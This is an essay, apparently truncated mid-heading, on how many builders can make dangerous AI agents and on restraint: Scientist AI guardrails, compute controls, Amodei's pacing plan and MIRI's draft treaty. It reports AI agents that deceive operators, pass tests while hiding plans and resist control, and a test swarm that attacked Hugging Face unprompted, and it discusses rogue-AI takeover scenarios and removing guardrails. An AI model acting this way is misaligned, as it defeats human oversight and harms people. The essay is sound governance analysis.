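# The number of actors able to build dangerous AI agents, and what it means for restraint

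## The problem: one careful developer among many builders

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. If a program crashes, a chatbot can explain why, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again until the program works or its budget runs out. Businesses want finished work more than answers, so the few companies that train frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) now put much of their effort into agents.

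Some researchers think developers shouldn't build AI agents, at least for now. They worry about dangerous agents, meaning agents capable enough to cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or by acting outside their operators' control. They would prefer non-agentic AI, which predicts, explains or answers questions but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award winner, has proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

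Even if the safe system works, building it does nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous agent. Proposals of this kind have always met that objection, and its strength depends on how many others could build such an agent.

### What turns a system into an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because its programmers built it to pick moves that lead to wins. The paper argues that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in a dangerous way, and that removing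 any one would therefore eliminate most of that risk.

On this account, a language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no goal. But a user can write a goal into the input, and the model then outputs roughly what a person with that goal would write next. The goal is in the text and software around the model, and whoever runs the model controls both.

### Scientist AI in outline

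Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals, and its only action is to return a number. A user supplies context *x* and a statement *y*, and the system estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability that *y* is true given *x* and the training data. In the 2025 version, a world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine averages over those theories to estimate this probability. The system keeps no memory between queries.

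Most of the novelty is in the training. Today's language models learn to continue human text and then to give answers that people approve of, and Bengio thinks both steps bring in goals that nobody chose, including self-preservation. He would instead label nearly all text as a record of what somebody said. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he used the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. The training data would record only that they said it, and the system would have to find the most probable explanation for why they did. The Earth might be flat, or these people might share a false belief, and the second explanation fits the rest of the data much better.

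*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition called consequence-invariance, which means that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. Rewarding a system for its future accuracy would give it a reason to make the world easier to predict. A system fitted to a fixed body of past data gets no such reward.

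The 2025 paper lists three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to suggest hypotheses and pick the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. Developers could use it as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks the harmful ones. Researchers could also use it to work out how to build safer and much more capable AI. They would not want to trust an agent with that work if it might be deceiving them.

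The most concrete of these is the guardrail, which in the 2026 design compares the probability of harm if an action goes ahead with the probability of harm if the system withholds it. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and blocks the action when the difference exceeds a threshold α. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one supervisory part of a larger safety architecture, mentions an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch raises the probability of some harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −4.6, a difference of 2.3, so the guardrail blocks the patch if α is 1 and allows it if α is 3. Bengio thinks society should decide the threshold, but in practice whoever runs the system sets it and can also delete the check.

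So far there is a theory and a research programme, but no full-scale system. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with governments' help. The plan used to stop at a non-agentic system, but Bengio now wants to follow the guardrail with an agent built on the same principles, with the same kind of guarantee.

### The objection, in Bengio's own words

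In May 2023, before he had a design for safe AI, Bengio wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, "it is not clear how to prevent potentially rogue AIs from also being built". He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.

In his simplest scenario, one or a few people who want to kill on a huge scale use a generally accessible recipe to build a rogue AI. This requires no accident and no race between companies. Such people are rare, and at present they mostly lack the means. A nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise to build, and it destroys one city or region. A public recipe and affordable hardware would give such people the means, and the harm might not stay local.

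Bengio acknowledges that this argument is about what could happen. It also assumes that the rest of the world could not contain what one person built, even though others would have capable AI too. If that assumption holds, the danger depends mostly on the worst builder rather than on how careful the typical one is, and a larger group is more likely to include a very bad builder.

Near the end of the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask why anybody should build superintelligence while nobody knows how to do it safely. One reason they give is that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to protect it from a rogue one. A rogue agent could appear if hostile actors turned a non-agentic system into an agent, roughly by repeatedly asking it which action would best serve a goal and carrying out the answers. It could also appear if somebody used an uncontrolled superintelligence to threaten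 other countries. "Regulations and treaties can reduce these risks but cannot remove them entirely", they write. Although they propose AI without agency, they leave open the possibility of building a superintelligent agent because of what other people might do.

Converting Scientist AI into a dangerous agent and building one without it are separate risks. Scientist AI's makers can reduce the first by keeping its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) secret, screening queries and choosing who gets access. These precautions don't stop anyone from building a dangerous agent without Scientist AI.

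The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. It applies only to builders who follow the paper's method. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse out of scope, along with the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. A guardrail also restrains only the agents that somebody has chosen to put behind it. Bengio acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail, and said that technical safety therefore has to come with international agreements.

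### Unilateral restraint

A builder here means any company, state, group or person able to produce a working agent, by any route. Unilateral restraint is a builder's decision not to make or release something dangerous while others remain free to do so. Examples include a laboratory that develops Scientist AI but declines to develop agents, and a company that trains a powerful model but keeps it off the market. Laws and treaties differ from unilateral restraint because they bind builders who would have preferred to go ahead.

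Restraint of this sort puts the developer that shows it at a disadvantage. According to Bengio, a company that put safety first and held back a dangerous model would drop out of the race and become irrelevant. If he is right, the few companies that train frontier models may lose their most careful member each time one of them holds back a model for safety reasons.

Developers can also use the objection as a reason to carry on. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, paraphrased the AI company Anthropic's view as "we have to do this work because others would otherwise do it more dangerously", and Bengio agreed that this was the logic. That reasoning only works if the company has rivals close behind that are able to build the same agent.

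### Four routes to an agent

The number of builders depends on how they get a working agent. There are at least four ways, and their requirements are very different.

The expensive way is to train a frontier model from scratch and turn it into an agent, which takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The other three ways start from a model that somebody else has trained. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter these open-weight models. A builder can train such a model further to give it new skills or remove its refusals. A builder can also leave the weights unchanged and write a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of repeated steps so that it works as an agent. A scaffold can also use a model from a provider, a company that keeps its model's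 weights and serves the model to others over a network.

| Route | Money | Chips | Skill | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model from scratch | Billions of dollars | A very large cluster | A large team of specialists | None, unless a law requires it |
| Train an open-weight model further | A small fraction of that | Enough to train the model, owned or rented | Some experience of training models | None in practice, once the weights are public |
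| Scaffold an open-weight model | The cost of running it | Enough to run the model | Ordinary programming | None in practice, once the weights are public |
| Scaffold a provider's model | Usage fees | None | Ordinary programming | The provider's, which it can withdraw |

Bengio puts the cost of a full-scale Scientist AI in the billions, and expects training it to cost about as much as training a conventional model. He describes further training of an existing model as much cheaper, and LawZero plans to rely on it. Its early guardrail may well be an open-weight model with some extra training, since a non-profit cannot pay for a frontier model. People with worse intentions can also save money by building on existing open-weight models.

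Scaffolding a language model into an agent was already easy when Bengio wrote about rogue AI in 2023. He cited Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran a language model in a loop towards a user's goal, as proof that people could turn models with little agency of their own into goal-driven systems. He also expected that any hacker would be able to add their own instructions to an open model if hardware kept getting cheaper and open-source development continued. In his view, this was tolerable because the models of the time were not capable enough for the worst instructions to succeed.

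That qualification still matters, because a route is only as dangerous as the model it uses. A person with a laptop and a payment card can build an agent in an afternoon, but almost certainly not a dangerous one. Only a builder who trains a frontier model gets both power and independence, and the other routes involve a trade-off between them. A downstream builder (one who makes agents on top of a model that someone else trained) can get close to the best capabilities in the world by scaffolding a provider's model, but the provider can refuse the customer or cut off the account. Nobody can cut off an open-weight model, but it may be well behind the frontier. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is called the open-weight lag. It largely determines the pace of diffusion, the spread of a capability from the developers who first have it to everybody else.

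A raw count of builders can therefore mislead in either direction. The number that matters for restraint is how many can produce a *dangerous* agent without the consent of someone who might refuse. Thousands of downstream builders who all rely on the same few providers are closer to a few builders in this respect, because those providers can refuse them all. But a single developer that publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model can turn a few builders into thousands overnight, and it cannot take the weights back.

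If only a few actors can build dangerous AI agents, their designs and their agreements with one another can decide the outcome, but no single builder's choice can decide it when there are many builders, however good the design.

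## The view that restraint by the leading developers can be enough

The case for relying on a few developers starts with training compute. If a model's abilities depend mainly on how much compute went into training it, new abilities, including dangerous ones, should appear first in the largest training runs. Only a few companies can pay for those runs, and they all need the same specialised chips, which come from a very short supply chain. An agreement among these companies and the governments with power over them would therefore cover every developer likely to reach a new dangerous capability first.

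Each step of the argument has some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, argues that a model's quality depends mainly on its training compute. It says better algorithms give neither the United States nor China much of an edge, because advances in one country soon reach the other. The post credits America's lead in chips to Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and puts American compute at about ten times China's. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure that places 74 per cent of the world's compute in the United States. If that is right, rules in one country would cover most of the hardware.

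Supporters of this view disagree about who should do the restraining. Some want regulators to control the hardware, others would start with the companies, and Bengio would give much of the work to public laboratories.

### Control of the resources

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and two colleagues (2024) want the law to stop anyone from building the most dangerous agents. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose their actions to achieve a goal far in the future. A capable agent of this kind has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, since people who understood its plans might stop it. Regulators usually deal with a risky product by testing it and keeping it off the market if it fails. Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger here, presumably because an agent that can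 deceive its operators can also behave well during a test.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting, which would help a regulator find an unlawful project before it produced an agent.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these resources to control. Chips are physical objects made by only a few firms, so a government can detect large collections of them, count them and keep them from particular buyers, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes. The government could then see who was training large models, direct compute towards useful projects and cut off a developer who broke the rules. They also warn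 that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a milder rule in June 2026 that is also based on compute. Outside assessors would test every model above a compute threshold, and the state could block or reverse a release if they found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that might speed up the other three. The threshold exempts small builders, which is reasonable as long as only large training runs produce dangerous models. But the rule relies on testing, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests can catch the most capable planners.

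### Coordination between companies

Three months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He thinks this has begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to control the results. The other reason is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

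His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law makes some of these agreements difficult, so governments would have to help. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

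Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, so researchers can learn more from studying them. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if developers spend it on alignment.

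He thinks the democracies' lead over China determines how far they can slow down. Kumari reports his argument that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than that lead. He would therefore combine the slowdown with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft of model weights. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

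He would begin with narrow agreements with China, which might ban AI assistance with biological weapons and require tests of powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A more ambitious agreement would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column, objects that nobody could verify a speed limit. Cold War treaties capped missiles, which can be counted by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, if both governments let them in. Chips are easier to count than progress is to measure, which is one argument for controlling resources.

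Amodei doesn't expect companies to do this out of goodwill. He prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). In November 2026 he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit recursive self-improvement and the general pace of frontier development.

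Dario Amodei still thinks that one company can influence the rest by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that are easy to adopt. Giving outsiders employee-like access is harder, because companies have trade secrets to protect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the access that "employee-like" implies.

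### Public laboratories and a coalition of governments

Bengio has less faith in companies. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he assumes that regulation will fail somewhere because some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners, and terrorists will ignore the law. He therefore proposes a "Plan B", a network of laboratories that would develop safe AI systems to defend humanity against rogue ones.

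The laboratories would be independent non-profits in several democracies, with mostly public funding and an umbrella organisation to coordinate them. Bengio rejects companies for this work because their investors would push for market dominance. He adds that an AI that can't act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. He rejects direct government control because a government might use the technology to dominate other countries or its own opponents. There would have to be several laboratories so that, if one lost control of a system, the others would have systems at least as capable to use against it.

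The laboratories would share their advances with one another but keep many of them from the rest of the world. Bengio expects the builders of rogue AI to work from the latest published research, so unpublished work could keep the defenders ahead. Under his plan, some dangerous agents may still exist outside the network, and the laboratories would try to outmatch them. This would be hard for a group of non-profits, which would have to keep up with the best commercial models while refusing most ways to make money from such models.

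By 2026 he was proposing a larger role for governments. In the 80,000 Hours interview he suggested that a coalition of perhaps ten governments should fund the most advanced AI systems under a treaty with verification. He sees the present race as something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company or country cuts corners on safety to keep up, although all would be better off if none did. With verification, governments that don't trust each other could still prefer the treaty to having none. The coalition would ideally start with democracies and later grow to include the whole world.

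Wiblin pointed out that ten or twenty governments, which unlike companies have armies, could oppress everybody else together, or that one of them might seize control of the coalition. Bengio answered that the members would need a clear contract about their mission, and that a group can survive one bad member better than a single government can survive its own corruption. He didn't claim this was certain to work.

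It is also unclear how countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia could compete with the leading companies. Wiblin suggested that they might bet on a safer design that those companies aren't seriously pursuing. Bengio agreed, and added that a reliable system would give these countries something to trade in negotiations with larger powers.

### If the safe system is just as capable

Restraint would be easier for developers if the safe option were as good as the dangerous one, and Bengio thinks it can be. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a conventional model trained with the same data and compute, because it would learn the causes behind what it observes. Causal laws stay the same when circumstances change, so a system that had learned them should cope better with unfamiliar situations. A company could then adopt the safe design without falling behind its rivals, though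 it would still have to do the work of switching.

Governments would also find it easier to demand proof of safety from every developer. Today a company can object that nobody knows how to prove safety, or that foreign rivals will overtake it while it tries. Both objections would be much weaker once somebody had built a competitive system with good evidence that it was safe. Bengio hopes that public concern will lead governments to regulate companies or make them liable for harm, so that investing in safety becomes profitable.

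Wiblin was sceptical of the claim about capability, since companies would surely be investing in a design that promised better performance. Bengio replied that they are too busy competing with one another to consider a new approach, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. The claim is also hard to test. LawZero has found that most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their original training fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score therefore might not mean that the safe version is less capable.

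Businesses care most about how agents compare, and Bengio says the agentic version of Scientist AI "might take more years than months". Even if Scientist AI succeeded completely, it would remove only the competitive reason for building something dangerous.

### Today's builders and tomorrow's

The main objection to all of these plans is that they cover only today's builders. A handful of companies and states can reach an agreement because so few others can afford to train a frontier model. As chips improve and efficient methods spread, reproducing a given capability takes less money and compute, so more builders can do it while staying under a fixed compute threshold. Others won't need to train a frontier model at all if they can download one. The American Conservative criticizes Amodei's September essay for not mentioning open models. In the sequel, Amodei describes "a world with a sizable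 number of actors that can build powerful AI", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few companies can resolve the problem among themselves.

Supporters can reply that restraint needs to hold only for a limited time. Amodei wants a year or two to make AI safer, and he expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against those that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. Bengio's network depends on a similar hope. On this view, restraint is enough if the world has prepared by the time the leaders lose their monopoly.

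The leaders may still have less than a year or two to spare. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because American companies often hold back their best models for a while, which brings the lead to about nine months. If Chinese companies carried on at full speed, a slowdown that delayed American companies by a year would eliminate that lead.

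ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from following the Americans. It relies on estimates by the think tank IFP, which starts from the top American companies' roughly sixteenfold advantage in compute over the Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. With fewer new American models to learn from, they would lose some of that help. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies and keep its lead without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

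The evidence for the distillation figure is scarce, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. But if the figure is roughly right, the leaders have more time than the seven-month gap suggests, because their restraint would also delay their closest followers. Restraint wouldn't remove any model that others had already downloaded.

The time gained through restraint also has to yield protection against developers who never agreed to the plan. Better alignment methods protect people only from the systems of developers who use them. The world would need other defences against everyone else's systems, and some, such as replacing vulnerable software in hospitals and power stations, could easily take longer than two years.

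## The view that only a limit binding every builder can work

Even if the leading developers hold back, some of the dangerous agents that others build may be impossible to defend against. The leaders' restraint would then only postpone the disaster. People who expect this want a limit that binds every builder.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

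Bostrom's main example is an imagined history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, the authorities could have confiscated glass and batteries, but stray pieces of glass would have remained for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people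 abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the police execute anyone they catch with the banned materials.

Most people would never use such a bomb, but the argument holds if even a few would. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. They might act out of hatred or delusion, or just to see what happens. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and can't be deterred, which comes to at least eight thousand people worldwide. Halving their number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because one of them would be enough if the technology were sufficiently destructive.

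A technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make than a nuclear bomb built from glass and a battery. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Similarly, a dangerous AI agent could be far too difficult for one person with a laptop to build and still be within reach of too many groups.

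Bostrom's general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in two ways. States would need to be able to stop any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. The world would also need a reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it's false. One actor's decision to be more careful would do "basically nothing" about a threat like easy nukes.

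Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the recordings that it flags. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Building it would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so waiting for the discovery is risky. But he also says that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never give up power. He doesn't judge whether the protection would be worth it.

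*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage. People often claim this about guns, germs or computers, but the post's author has yet to see a data series that shows it for any of them. For AI, there is at least a measurable fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but that trend reflects what people can build, not how much harm they do.

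### The AI version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a more extreme claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with anything like today's methods and understanding, it will lead to human extinction. Developers run a training process that sets a model's billions of weights instead of writing its goals by hand. Nobody can read the resulting goals off those weights or edit them reliably. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

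On this account, even a well-meaning company could cause harm by building a dangerous AI agent. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, by contrast, the danger would come from the worst people in the world.

Another of Bostrom's thought experiments fits better. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everybody, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might therefore have gone ahead.

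MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused together, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. It concludes that a halt has to cover every country.

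The idea of a worldwide cap on compute predates MIRI's draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium above one compute threshold and regulation tied to another. MIRI's draft is far more detailed, but it is still an illustration. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the book's website, the drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

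### What the draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues set their limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

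These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A developer under the agreement could therefore use less than a tenth of the compute that went into GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting compute, which inspectors can measure. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous either, and Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high. Better algorithms also get more out of the same compute, and some of that progress would happen before governments signed an agreement. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as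 past trends suggest, after two years a run at the limit could match one that takes nine times as much compute today.

The limits also have to suit what inspectors can find. Under the draft, owners could keep their chips, but any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A group that stayed just within the 16-chip allowance could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

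A very large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The rule is therefore hardest to enforce near its threshold.

A cap on compute wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Developers could still work on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher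 and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, which they consider few enough to track. They admit that a handful of people pursuing a completely different approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to catch.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to run. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they judged that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors would mainly have to tell training apart from ordinary use. That judgment may already be out of date. Amodei thinks AI systems have begun to help build better ones, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, not a training run. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, the rules must also cover its use, and that this would require more invasive monitoring.

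### A limit or a lost cause

The limit would apply to Scientist AI too. The draft makes no general exception for non-agentic AI, and a system that costs billions of dollars to train would far exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. LawZero could ask for an exemption. The agreement's technical body could grant one to projects it considered safe, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

Safe designs would still matter because they are one way to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work. Somebody would have to do this research during the halt, which might last for decades.

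Some more fatalistic critics of Scientist AI argue that a system learns what causes what by acting on the world and observing the result, because correlations in data are compatible with many causes. A laboratory that doesn't let its AI act would therefore always be behind those that do. If others will build the dangerous system anyway, the careful developer seems to fall behind without achieving anything.

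The claim about learning is too strong. Human writing is full of causal knowledge, including the results of past experiments, and Scientist AI could propose new experiments for people to carry out. But even if the critics are right that the safe design will always be weaker, that is a disadvantage only while stronger designs are legal. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one developer's restraint can't save anybody, and conclude that governments should stop every other developer too.

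Accepting the fatalist conclusion also helps bring about the predicted outcome, because builders who accept it keep building. Anthropic reasons similarly, and Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying superintelligence would come with or without him.

One can also be fatalistic about the treaty, believing that only a universal ban would work but that governments will never agree to one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist now. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a public campaign could create it quickly. It suggests starting with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs,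 and only later negotiate verifiable limits.

### Surveillance, power and states that refuse

Scher and colleagues want to enforce a universal limit by monitoring chips, which would avoid the need to monitor everyone, as the neck tags would. Few individuals own 16 H100s, so most people would never meet an inspector. They also want to restrict research, partly because they expect that home computers would otherwise become powerful enough to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Still, several thousand researchers would have to accept interviews and checks on their employment because of what they know.

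The agreement would also give the United States and China a great deal of power. They would be the first members of its executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need written approval from both, unless the project was exempt. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such a system, but think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That comparison is only relevant if somebody manages to align one, which they think is unlikely on the present course. Their stronger reason for accepting the risk of abuse is that they expect the present course to end in extinction.

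The hardest objection concerns states that refuse to join. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead, but say a ban needs monitoring and strict enforcement. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could together get nearly every other country to join. Access to AI chips would generally be limited to members, and non-members could also face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project or bomb its data centre. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression, but a state that never signed would have made no such promise. If that state had nuclear weapons, the strike could itself cause a catastrophe.

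Both sides can cite the history of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, partly thanks to treaties, and inspectors routinely monitor hundreds of nuclear sites. But India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built it after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues don't think it would survive even one superintelligence, so their agreement would have to work much better than the treaty it is modeled on. They acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

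### Cheap building and the case of five builders

The argument from easy nukes depends on the bomb becoming cheap to build. If only five organisations could make it, probably none of them would want to destroy the world, and everyone else could watch all five. Bostrom says that a handful of states able to launch a nuclear first strike wouldn't be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The situation becomes worrying when ordinary motives, such as the fear that a rival will strike first, give each state a reason to strike.

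If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control a superintelligence built with present methods, their argument holds however few builders there are and however responsible they are. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore largely about how hard alignment is. Someone who expects a careful developer to succeed will worry mainly about careless and malicious ones, and there will be more of those as building gets cheaper.

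Enforcement, however, depends on dangerous models being expensive to build. Inspectors can count chips as long as a dangerous model requires a huge data centre. If a few dozen chips were enough, inspectors would struggle to find them. If home computers were enough, the draft's methods would fail, and something closer to Bostrom's neck tags might be the only option. A universal limit is easiest to enforce when there are few builders, but that is also when it looks least necessary to anyone who trusts them.

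If there were exactly five builders, an agreement among the leaders would also bind everyone. Amodei would use it to slow the five down, and MIRI's team would use it to stop them. Either agreement would no longer cover every builder once a sixth appeared.

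## The views that wide access can be managed or is safer

Some researchers assume that a sixth builder will appear, and eventually hundreds more. They don't think any agreement can prevent this for long, so they focus more on how everyone else should respond. Some want to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. Others welcome the spread because they think people would be safer with many builders than with few.

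### Why nonproliferation gets harder

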